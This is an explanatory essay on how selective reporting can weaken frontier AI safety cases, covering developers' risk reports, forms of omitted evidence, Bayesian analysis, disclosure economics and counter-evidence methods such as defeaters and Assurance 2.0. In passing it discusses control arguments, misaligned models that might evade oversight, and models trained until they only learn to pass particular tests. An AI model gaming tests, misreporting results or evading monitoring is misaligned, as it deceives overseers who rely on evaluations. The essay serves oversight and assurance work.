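# Selective reporting in frontier AI safety cases: how missing evidence is supposed to be caught

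## Safety cases and the documents AI developers publish

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The company that builds a model usually also writes its safety case, so outsiders depend on that company for both the test results and the choice of which results to show. If the company leaves out a failed test or an internal objection, the published argument may look no weaker for the omission.

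*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gave an early and fairly complete account of how safety cases would work for AI. In this account, the reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to explain why the information provided is enough to show otherwise. A collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices therefore does not make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the term almost the same way but adds that the argument must be "defensible".

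Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about the older approach, in which companies followed fixed design rules and nobody pushed them to assess the safety of the whole system. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must now approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. They report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, while critics say they give false assurance.

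### A small example

Suppose a company wants to offer a model to anyone with a free account, and has to show that the model cannot help with a serious cyberattack.

That sentence is the top claim. Nobody can test it directly, so the company breaks it into smaller claims that people can check. One might be that every seriously damaging attack takes certain skills, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software and then moving through a network without setting off alarms. Another would be that the model lacks those skills, whether it works alone or assists a moderately competent person. The company would also need to claim that easy improvements after release, such as better prompts or added tools, will not give the model those skills for some stated period.

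The argument is the reasoning that leads from the small claims to the large one. In this case, the reasoning is that an attack needs these skills, the model supplies none of them, nothing likely to happen soon will change that, and so the model cannot give serious help. If there is another route to a damaging attack (perhaps tricking thousands of employees with tailored emails), the argument fails even if every test result is correct. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to check both whether the small claims imply the large one and whether the evidence supports each small claim.

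The evidence is the observable material that supports these claims. For the list of skills, it might be a record of the company's consultations with security experts. For the claim that the model lacks those skills, it would be scores on hacking exercises and perhaps a trial comparing people working with and without the model. For the claim about later improvements, it would be a forecast.

Buhl and colleagues also insist on a statement of scope, which gives the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch of a case, the developer allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Once the system's gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch also requires the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one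 in ten million. Hacking exercises cannot measure a probability that low. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration, and they expect early cases to use stand-ins, such as capability thresholds.

### Inability arguments and the alternatives

The cyberattack example is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases for frontier AI to take this form, partly because developers already had tests for dangerous capabilities.

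An inability argument uses a model's failures as evidence, but a model may fail a hacking exercise because it lacks the skill or because the testers prompted it badly, gave it too few attempts or withheld a tool it needed. The argument is therefore only as good as the elicitation behind it, meaning the effort to draw out the model's best performance. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, keeps a self-review from October 2024 on its policy page. In it, the company found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It had disclosed the limitation in an internal report, and it believed the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low.

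For a model that *could* do the harm, a developer needs a different argument. Buhl and colleagues take three from earlier work by Clymer and co-authors:

- A control argument holds that measures around the model would stop it from causing serious harm.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the model reliably will not cause the harm, although it could.
- A deference argument rests on other AI systems, which have checked the model and found it safe.

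In 2024, none of these had well-established methods. Buhl and colleagues still expected developers to need them, because AI systems would eventually become too capable for anyone to believe they were unable to cause harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a safety case in substance, though not in name, and it already mixes inability, trustworthiness and control arguments. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, has a "core argument" of eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claims 2 to 4 are closer to trustworthiness and cover how likely harmful misalignment is and how much damage to expect from it. Claims 5 and 6 are control claims. Under the sixth, which is worded cautiously, mitigation of catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely" if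 a model were thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing. The last two claims concern the quality of the threat modelling and the risk that someone misaligns a model on purpose.

### Four kinds of document

AI developers rarely publish documents titled "safety case". They more often publish safety frameworks, system cards or risk reports.

A safety framework is a company-wide policy that states which catastrophic risks a developer looks for, which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards, and what the developer plans to do if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A developer that fully follows its framework would still have to justify the framework to have a safety case, for example by explaining why a model just under a capability threshold is safe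 enough to release.

A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. It contains a lot of evidence, but the argument is often implicit. In a risk report, as Anthropic uses the term, the company sets out how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together across its models, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

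| Document | What it covers | Who writes it | Who reviews it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One system in one setting | The developer | Ideally an independent third party | Company leaders or a regulator deciding whether to go ahead |
| System card | One model, at release | The developer, sometimes with results from outside testers | No fixed outside reviewer | Customers, researchers, the public |
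| Risk report (Anthropic) | All public models and some internal ones, at a set date | Anthropic's own specialists | Colleagues, and in some cases outside reviewers | Anthropic's executives and board; the public, in redacted form |
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | The developer | Its leadership and board | Staff who apply it, and outsiders who hold the company to it |

### What the leading developers commit to

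Anthropic's risk reports began as a narrower requirement. Under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" about misalignment if a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that it was relying on more subjective judgements than it liked, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the earlier one and made risk reports a standing requirement.

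Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4, in force from 8 July. Under this version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every public model and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. The policy also calls for a published analysis of any newly released model that is significantly more capable, though a release does not by itself call for a new risk report.

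Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. After they approve it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, receive the report and the internal feedback. The board and the Trust need to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

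Anthropic says it will "work toward" outside review. It must obtain an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the current threshold for automated AI research.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met that threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and by what it expects from future models. In a system card dated the day before, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible, because either the pace of progress or a single model can meet the threshold. But they make the review rule awkward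 to apply, since that rule is about particular models. Anthropic's separate list of plans for the threshold includes outside review of its risk reports, so the next report should be reviewed however the rule is read.

Anthropic does not promise to hold back a model whenever it lacks a convincing safety case. It recommends that the whole industry meet that standard by making a "strong argument" that each major risk is low, but says it cannot commit to doing so alone. It binds itself only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move to version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice.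 Both views can be right, since outsiders now have more of Anthropic's reasoning to check, but a weak argument does not automatically stop a release.

The other two large developers rely on internal approval. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve that plan. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to company leadership and a board committee. In May 2026, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal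 models that might get around human oversight.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require more, and proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks under these principles before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training or deployment if they found the risk unacceptable. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer's argument has to rest on forecasts, results from earlier models and planned safeguards.

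### Who holds the evidence

For now, most of what the public knows about these risks comes from the companies themselves. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) makes this point in a story about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote afterwards that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Those may be good reasons, but they also suit a company with shares to sell, and an outsider who cannot see the redacted passages has little means of telling how much each motive mattered.

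Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report, so readers can tell that something was removed. They may not be able to tell whether evidence was left out earlier, when the report's contents were chosen. In the policy's list of contents for a risk report, Anthropic promises to document its evaluations and their results, and to include other evidence it considered "as appropriate". That list does not require it to report every test it ran or every setting it tried.

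The company with the cyberattack claim might run its hacking exercise with ten different combinations of prompts and tools, and find that the model broke into the target under one of them. If someone decides that combination was unrealistic, the safety case might present only the other nine. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers reproduce a selection of the developer's evaluations, but a reviewer who reran any of those nine would get the result the company reported.

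## What selective reporting is and how it changes a conclusion

Selective reporting means choosing which results, analyses or opinions to present based on what they show, without telling the reader. The company in the cyberattack example did this when it published nine of its ten hacking runs and left out the one that succeeded. If it had dropped the tenth run because the run finished too late, and would have dropped it whatever the result, readers would have less information, but the company wouldn't have chosen that information to favour a conclusion. If it had published nine runs and added that a tenth succeeded under conditions it considered unrealistic, readers could disagree with that judgement or ask what the conditions were.

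The definition of selective reporting does not depend on motive. Whoever set the tenth run aside may sincerely have thought it unrealistic, and may never have asked whether the other nine were realistic because nothing about them seemed to need checking. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats blind spots as inevitable when developers assess their own systems. Leaving motive out also makes the definition easier to apply for outsiders, who do not have to prove intent. The drawback is that the definition covers both careless and cynical engineers, so a finding of selective reporting does not establish bad faith.

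### Fabrication, redaction, error and weak tests

Selective reporting differs from fabrication in that every sentence in the report can be true. Fabrication means reporting a result that never happened, and a reviewer who reruns the test has a fair chance of exposing it.

When a company marks a redaction, readers at least know what to ask about. They may suspect, perhaps correctly, that the company blacked out a table because of the scores in it, but they know the table exists.

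Honest errors tend to cancel out over many tests. A tester who copies a score into the wrong row, for example, may make the model look either more or less dangerous. Selective reporting biases the results in the same direction every time, and extra tests make the bias worse because they give the company more results to choose from.

A weak test can give false reassurance even when nothing is left out. Suppose a company gives its model two attempts at an exercise where a real attacker could make two hundred, and reports both the score and the number of attempts. The evidence is weak, but readers can see that. If the company had also run the exercise with two hundred attempts, and published only the two-attempt score because it showed no dangerous skill, the report would be selective, even if the wording in the system card were identical.

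### The forms it takes

Selection can happen at any stage between the raw log of a test and the published report. The examples below all concern the company that wants to show its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack.

| What the company selects | Example |
|---|---|
| Results | The model broke into one of four test networks, and the system card covers the other three. |
| Runs | The company ran the same exercise three times and reports the run with the lowest score. |
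| Model versions | It reports the score of an early version because the version it released did better at hacking. |
| Elicitation settings | It reports scores from a basic prompt after a better prompt had doubled them. |
| Thresholds | The model scores 25% against a danger threshold of 20%, and the company moves the threshold to 30%. |
| Wording | Testers wrote that the model "completed most of the attack", and the published text has "showed some relevant skills". |
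| Opinions | One of the security specialists concluded that the model gives serious help, and the safety case records only the majority view. |
| Whole reports | The company commissions an outside test, dislikes the findings, and publishes neither the report nor the fact that it asked for one. |

The choices about runs, versions, settings and thresholds are especially hard to spot because each option looks reasonable by itself. Three runs, two versions, three prompts and two possible thresholds make 36 combinations. A company that picks one after seeing the outcomes has more than one chance of finding a clean result, though fewer than 36 separate chances because the combinations overlap. A reader of the system card sees only the chosen combination and has no reason to think about the rest.

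When a company softens its wording instead of omitting a result, the reader still knows which exercise the company ran and roughly how it went, but not the degree of success. That degree may decide whether an inability argument holds.

### Hard cases

Suppose the model takes over the target, and an engineer then discovers that the administrator's password was in a text file on the first machine. The run no longer measures hacking skill, so discarding it is reasonable. But it matters whether the engineer searched as hard for bugs in the runs where the model failed, because a broken tool or a dropped connection would have made the model look less capable than it is. If the company inspects only its alarming results, each correction will be defensible, but they will all make the model look less capable. The company can avoid this by setting the grounds for exclusion in advance and applying them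 to every run. More simply, it can report the discarded run and give the reason.

Selective reporting does not include tests that a company never ran for fear of what it would find, because they produced no result to leave out. This is deliberate avoidance, and it needs a separate name because it needs a different remedy. A complete list of finished tests would reveal an omitted result but not an avoided test. Avoidance is hard to distinguish from ordinary economy, since companies also skip tests that cost too much or seem unlikely to be informative. One sign of avoidance is that the company would have paid for the test if it had expected a favorable result. Another is that an early trial went badly and the company then decided not to run the full version. In that case the early trial is itself a result, and leaving it out is selective reporting.

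A ten-page summary of a thousand pages of logs leaves out nearly everything, and its author picks what seems important, which depends on what the results show. Choosing this way is harmless if readers know the rule. A company that reports "the highest score from ten attempts" has chosen entirely by outcome, but it has disclosed the rule, and the highest score is the cautious choice when the claim is that a model lacks a skill. If the company reports "representative results" instead, readers can't tell how it chose them. A summary becomes selective when its author leaves out material that would change the reader's conclusion and gives no hint that such material exists. Deciding whether an omission meets that standard takes judgement, and the author is usually the person least well placed to decide.

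### Total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the rule of reasoning that selective reporting exploits. In his theory, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is a logical relation between the two. That probability can be correct for a small piece of evidence, but this doesn't mean anyone should act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that, under Carnap's "Requirement of Total Evidence", the probability gives a person fair betting odds only when it is based on all the relevant evidence available to that person.

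Further evidence can cancel the support that earlier evidence gave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), a stranger tells you that his name is Fritz, and you are entitled to believe him. Then you learn that he is a pathological liar. His word no longer supports the belief, although you have learned nothing direct about his name. Philosophers call this new evidence an undercutting defeater. If someone trustworthy had told you that his name was Leopold, that testimony would have been a rebutting defeater, which supports the opposite conclusion more directly.

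A company can leave out either a rebutting or an undercutting defeater. The successful break-in under the tenth combination rebuts the claim that the model lacks hacking skill. A note that the model's tools had crashed during several of the nine clean runs would undercut those runs. The note would be easier to lose, because it looks like a routine technical detail and its absence leaves no gap in the scores. Evidence that a company chose which runs to report by their outcomes is also an undercutting defeater. It weakens the support that the clean runs give the claim of safety, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

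Carnap's rule covers the evidence a person has, so a reader can apply it without seeing the missing runs. When a company publishes six clean tests, the reader's total evidence includes the company's decision to publish them as well as the results themselves.

### Six clean results out of twelve

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% probability that a model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, each test has a 50% chance of giving a bad result, independent of the other tests. If it is safe, every test comes out clean. The reader opens the system card and finds six clean results.

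Bayes' theorem gives the probability the reader should now have:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.1 \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{dangerous})}{0.1 \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{dangerous}) + 0.9 \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{safe})}$$

Here "report" means that the company published these six clean results. To fill in the formula, the reader has to work out how often a dangerous model would have led to the same report, and how often a safe one would have.

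If the company ran six tests and published all of them, a dangerous model would have had to pass all six to produce this report, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. A safe model would certainly have produced the same report. The formula therefore gives the probability that the model is dangerous as 0.0015625 / 0.9015625, or about 0.17%.

Now suppose the company ran twelve tests and always publishes six, choosing clean ones where it can. The system card will show only clean results whenever at least six of the twelve came out clean. For a dangerous model, there are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of clean and bad results, and 2,510 of them contain six or more clean ones, so a dangerous model would lead to the same report about 61.3% of the time. The formula gives 0.0613 / 0.9613, so the remaining doubt is about 6.4%, nearly forty times what it was with half as many tests.

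Finally, suppose the reader knows that the company ran twelve tests and would have published every clean result. Then the six missing results must have been bad. A safe model never gives a bad result, so the model is dangerous.

| What the reader knows about the company | Chance of this report if the model is dangerous | Chance of this report if it is safe | Probability that the model is dangerous |
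|---|---|---|---|
| It ran six tests and published them all | 1.6% | 100% | 0.17% |
| It ran twelve and always publishes six, clean ones first | 61.3% | 100% | 6.4% |
| It ran twelve and published every clean result, but no bad ones | 22.6% | 0% | 100% |

The six published results are the same in every row. If the company had run twelve tests, found them all clean and published all twelve, the probability would have dropped to about 0.003%, so a company with a safe model makes a weaker case by publishing only six.

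Running more tests gives a company more results to choose from. If it runs twenty tests and reports six, it has about a 98% chance of finding six clean results even if the model is dangerous. The reader should then put the probability that the model is dangerous at 9.8%, almost unchanged from before. Repeating only the tests with bad results is a milder form of selection, and engineers do this when they look for bugs only after an alarming run. If the company runs six tests and repeats each bad one once, a dangerous model has a 3/4 chance of coming out clean on each test and about an 18% chance of coming out clean on all six. A reader who knows about the repeats should put the probability of danger at 1.9%, more than ten times the figure for six tests without repeats.

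Even a slight suspicion of selective reporting can make a report much less reassuring. A reader might be 90% sure that the company ran six tests and published them all, but see a 10% chance that it ran twelve and chose which six to publish. The chance that a dangerous model would produce the report is then 0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 61.3%, or about 7.5%, and the probability that the model is dangerous, given the report, is 0.83%. That is nearly five times what it would be if the reader trusted the company completely. The same suspicion weakens an honest company's report unless the company can show how many tests it ran.

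Some of these assumptions are generous. Real tests share blind spots. If all six use the same weak prompt, a dangerous model that passes one may pass them all, and in the extreme case six clean results provide no more evidence than one. The probability of danger would then be 5.3% even without selective reporting. Real tests also raise false alarms. If a safe model gave a bad result one time in ten, six known bad results out of twelve would put the probability of danger at 98% instead of 100%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The 10% starting probability and the catch rate of one half are both arbitrary.

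An error of this size can matter a good deal in a full safety case. Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of a cyber-misuse case, with seven parts that all had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in every part. Suppose one part rests on the six clean tests. If the company reported everything, that part stands at 99.8% and clears the bar. If the company chose six from twelve, it stands at 93.6%, and confidence in the fragment falls to about 90% even with the other six parts at 99.3%. (This multiplies the seven figures together, as if the parts were independent.)

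### When silence is informative

In the last row of the table, the reader learned more from the missing results than from the published ones. Economists have studied when this happens, mostly between sellers and buyers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from zero to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller cannot lie but can stay silent or be vague. Buyers should conclude that a silent seller's box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by promising "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller does best by disclosing the true number, even though Grossman makes the conditions as favourable to concealment as he can, with a single seller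 and customers who will never come back.

A reader who applied this reasoning to safety reports would take "showed some relevant skills" to mean the greatest skill the phrase could honestly describe. But Grossman's result covers statements that can easily be checked afterwards, such as a count of apples. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Much of the soft wording in a system card is probably closer to the doctor's claim.

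Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who holds N pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The proof is short. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. If x is the full data, r(x) the report he makes and θ the quality of the product, then for every x

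$$E[\theta \mid x] \le E[\theta \mid r(x)]$$

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the two sides must have the same average over all possible data. If the right side is also never smaller, the two sides are equal everywhere. The salesman gains nothing by hiding data, because the buyer already assumes that whatever he hides is unfavourable.

Milgrom then considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown. The company that always publishes six tests out of twelve is a crude version of this salesman. If one of the six were bad, the reader could infer that every hidden result was bad too. But when all six are clean, the hidden results could be clean or bad, so the reader's estimate stays at 6.4%. A fixed limit on length therefore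 protects a company with bad news, because it gives an innocent explanation for the missing results.

These arguments hold only if the reader knows what evidence exists. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that N could instead be a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers so often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the models that Dye and later economists built, in which the seller only sometimes has private information. A seller with sufficiently bad news can then stay silent and pass for a seller who has no news.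 *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a quality test that is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but withholds a bad one, and buyers cannot tell that silence from an inconclusive test, so they think better of a poor product than they should.

Silence about a test quickly becomes weaker evidence of danger as readers become less sure that the company ran it. Suppose that the company would publish a clean result on one of the tests from the earlier example but stay silent about a bad one. If readers know that the company ran the test, they can be certain from its silence that the model is dangerous. If they think there was a 90% chance that it ran the test, whether or not the model is dangerous, silence raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 38%. If they think the chance was 50%, the probability rises to 14%, and if they think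 it was 10%, to 10.5%. In every case, a company that ran the test and got a bad result knows that its model is dangerous.

Readers of AI safety documents are mostly in the position that Dye described. They can guess that a developer tested for hacking skill if its safety framework calls for such tests, but they do not know how many exercises it ran, with which prompts, or on how many versions of the model. A public register of planned tests would bring them closer to the position of Grossman's buyers. It would not help much when a developer deliberately avoids finding something out, because Grossman's argument works only if the seller has the information. Such a developer can truthfully say that it has no result to report.

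Trade secrets also make bad results easier to hide. Dye excludes what he calls proprietary information, whose release could change the firm's future earnings, because the reasons for withholding it are obvious. AI developers have a lot of this information. When a developer says nothing about a test, the result may have been bad, but the developer may also be protecting a trade secret or may not have run the test at all. Each innocent explanation makes the silence less informative.

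### Would the report look the same if the model were unsafe?

Without remembering any algebra, a reader can ask how likely a report would be if the model were dangerous and how likely if it were safe, which is the comparison Bayes' theorem requires. If the report includes all six tests that were run, a dangerous model would lead to the same report 1 time in 64. If the six were chosen from twelve, it would do so more than half the time.

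A dangerous model given two attempts at a hard exercise will usually get the same clean score as a safe one, so the reader learns little from that score, even if the company reports it honestly and leaves nothing out. The reader also learns little from a statement such as "our experts were satisfied" if the company would have printed it with one expert in four objecting.

Selection can also act on the model instead of the report. Suppose a company tests its model repeatedly during training, changes the training whenever a result is bad, and releases the first version that passes every test. It then publishes every result for that version. This process guaranteed good results, even though the company left nothing out about the released model. The changes in training may have removed the dangerous skill, or they may only have taught the model to behave well on those particular tests, and the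 published results would be the same either way. A reader trying to tell which happened would want to know how many rounds of testing there were and how the earlier versions did. Results from tests that the company kept out of the process until the end would help more, because a model that had only learned to pass the other tests might well do badly on them.

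## The duty to search for evidence against the claim

When results are missing from a company's report, people outside the company can only trust the report less, but people inside can look for the results. Safety engineers have developed several ways of making them look. Each requires the people writing a safety case, or their colleagues, to search for evidence that the system is unsafe, known as counter-evidence, and to write down what they find.

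### Counter-evidence in defence contracts

The UK Ministry of Defence buys aircraft, ships and weapons from contractors who, like AI developers, write the safety cases for their own products. Its contracts can require them to follow Defence Standard 00-56, now numbered 00-056. The mandatory part of an older issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), does not contain the word "counter-evidence". Its closest clause required contractors to collect data from the system's use to validate the safety case and "strengthen where appropriate". If the data seemed to refute the safety case, they had to find out whether it did and, if so, make the system safe. Under that wording, contractors did not have to look for contrary evidence, though they might come across it while gathering support.

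The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) uses stronger wording. It now requires contractors to carry out engineering work "capable of detecting counter-evidence" and to name, in their safety management plan, the most effective methods for showing that a requirement is satisfied or for providing counter-evidence. According to a note, counter-evidence indicates that the system might not meet its safety requirements, and it can come from accidents, the engineering process or changes in the operating environment. Autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of how they work, so another note requires engineers to analyse any such behaviour and decide whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence.

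Suppose an AI developer had signed a contract on these terms for the model that supposedly cannot help with a serious cyberattack. A hacking exercise with only two attempts would probably not satisfy the first requirement, because even a dangerous model would usually fail both attempts and appear safe. The company would have to plan a test that was likely to expose such a model.

These clauses mostly govern how contractors look for evidence, and a company could run an excellent test and then leave out the result. To guard against that, the ministry can appoint an independent safety auditor. The contractor must give the auditor reasonable access to its safety records and tell the ministry early about any unavoidable restrictions. An auditor with that access could find the tenth hacking run. But the ministry can also drop individual requirements from a contract, so the protection depends on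 which ones it keeps.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. The example of Fritz included rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Safety engineers add a third category because they repair a fault in the evidence differently from a fault in the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues call a defeater "undermining" if it challenges the evidence, and "undercutting" only if it challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. By this definition, the note about tools crashing during the clean runs is undermining, although a philosopher might call it undercutting.

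| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example from the cyberattack case | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that the model lacks the skill | The model broke into the target under the tenth combination of prompts and tools | Proof that the break-in needed no skill, such as a password left in a text file |
| Undermining | The evidence | The tools crashed during several clean runs | New runs with working tools |
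| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Each exercise stopped after an hour, while a real attacker could let the model work for weeks | Longer runs, or evidence that more time does not help |

Writing the doubts down this way makes it harder to answer the wrong one. If someone objects that an hour is too short, the company can't reply that it has checked the scores and found them accurate.

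### Counting the doubts removed

*Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), written by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presents a method based on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Confidence in the claim grows as people identify defeaters and eliminate them. For example, one reason to believe a light will come on when someone flips the switch is that it always has before. A better reason is that someone has checked the bulb, the power and the wiring, and so has ruled out the ways it could fail. The method expresses confidence as a pair of numbers, so 2|3 means that people have identified three defeaters and eliminated two.

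The cyberattack claim might initially face three doubts: the prompt was weak, the model had too few attempts, and it lacked a tool that real attackers use. The company reruns the exercises with a better prompt and two hundred attempts, and the model still fails. This removes two of the three doubts, so the score is 2|3. If the model failed again with the old prompt, that would add a reassuring line to the system card but leave the score unchanged.

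But the second number depends on how thoroughly people search for doubts. If an engineer points out that the exercises were too short, the score drops to 2|4, and the claim looks weaker because someone examined it more carefully. A team that thought of only the first two doubts would have a perfect 2|2. The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. It is therefore more useful for tracking work on one claim than for comparing companies, and it means little unless people other than the authors can add doubts.

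There is also disagreement about whether removing a doubt should raise confidence above its original level. Suppose the company is 90% confident in a claim, discovers that its tools may have crashed, then checks the logs and finds that the tools had worked. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether its confidence should return to 90% or go higher. The answer probably depends on whether the 90% already allowed for crashes. If it did, ruling them out should raise the figure. If nobody had thought of crashes, the original figure was too high, and the check may only justify it.

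### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines the search for defeaters with rules for handling any that are found. The people writing a safety case first build a positive case, which leads from evidence to the top claim by logically valid steps. They then build a negative case by looking for defeaters and trying to resolve them. Finally, they list the remaining doubts and decide whether they are acceptable.

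Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a difficult part of the cyberattack claim, that the model poses no risk of *novel* attacks. A company cannot test a model's skill at a kind of attack nobody has thought of. Their hypothetical safety case therefore relies on the company detecting any new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days, and on the premise that no past novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection.

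The seven-day claim has three parts: monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, the company revises its safety case promptly, and it then takes the model offline within a day. Together, these support the seven-day limit only if the steps follow each other without delay, so Assurance 2.0 requires the safety case to state that assumption as a separate "side-claim". A reviewer can then ask whether someone might wait over a weekend for a meeting.

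Two other doubts are more serious. One is that attackers work hard to avoid detection, and some have exploited software flaws for long periods before anyone noticed. The other is that executives might not follow the emergency shutdown procedure, because they would lose money by shutting down a popular model. The company has tested the shutdown only in a drill. Under Assurance 2.0, if such a doubt holds up or nobody can settle it, the claim it attacks becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim above it, including the top one. The company can't offset an open doubt with favourable results, however many it has. It must answer the doubt, change the system or the argument, or show that what remains is minor enough to accept.

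Assurance 2.0 also uses counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite claim with their own sub-claims and evidence. In the cyberattack example, a second team would try to show that the model *does* give serious help. That team would want to see the most successful runs, so it would have more reason than the first team to ask whether there was a tenth run.

Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to weigh each item of evidence by how much it changes belief in the claim, since people may have been confident before they saw it. One of the measures they use is

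$$P(C \mid E) - P(C)$$

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. In the earlier example, the reader began with 90% confidence that the model was safe. Six clean results out of six raised this to 99.8%, so the evidence had a weight of 9.8 percentage points. Six clean results chosen from twelve raised it to only 93.6%, a weight of 3.6 points. The final figure of 93.6% still sounds high, but most of it comes from what the reader believed before the tests.

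A second item of evidence adds more if it would have been surprising without the claim being true. If F is the second item, it multiplies confidence in the claim by

$$\frac{P(F \mid C, E)}{P(F \mid E)}$$

If the first test found no problem, a second test with the same weak prompt will almost certainly find none either, so this ratio is close to one and confidence barely changes. A test with a different prompt and different tools could change it more.

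### Doubts that remain

Safety case writers still have to decide what to do about the doubts they cannot remove. Bloomfield and Rushby ask them to assess the risk from each one, including how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Barrett and colleagues had trouble doing this in their example, where the remaining doubt is that monitoring might take longer than a day to notice a novel attack. To assess that risk, experts have to estimate the damage from an attack that nobody has imagined, but the company relied on monitoring because nobody could make such an estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, but do not claim to have solved the problem.

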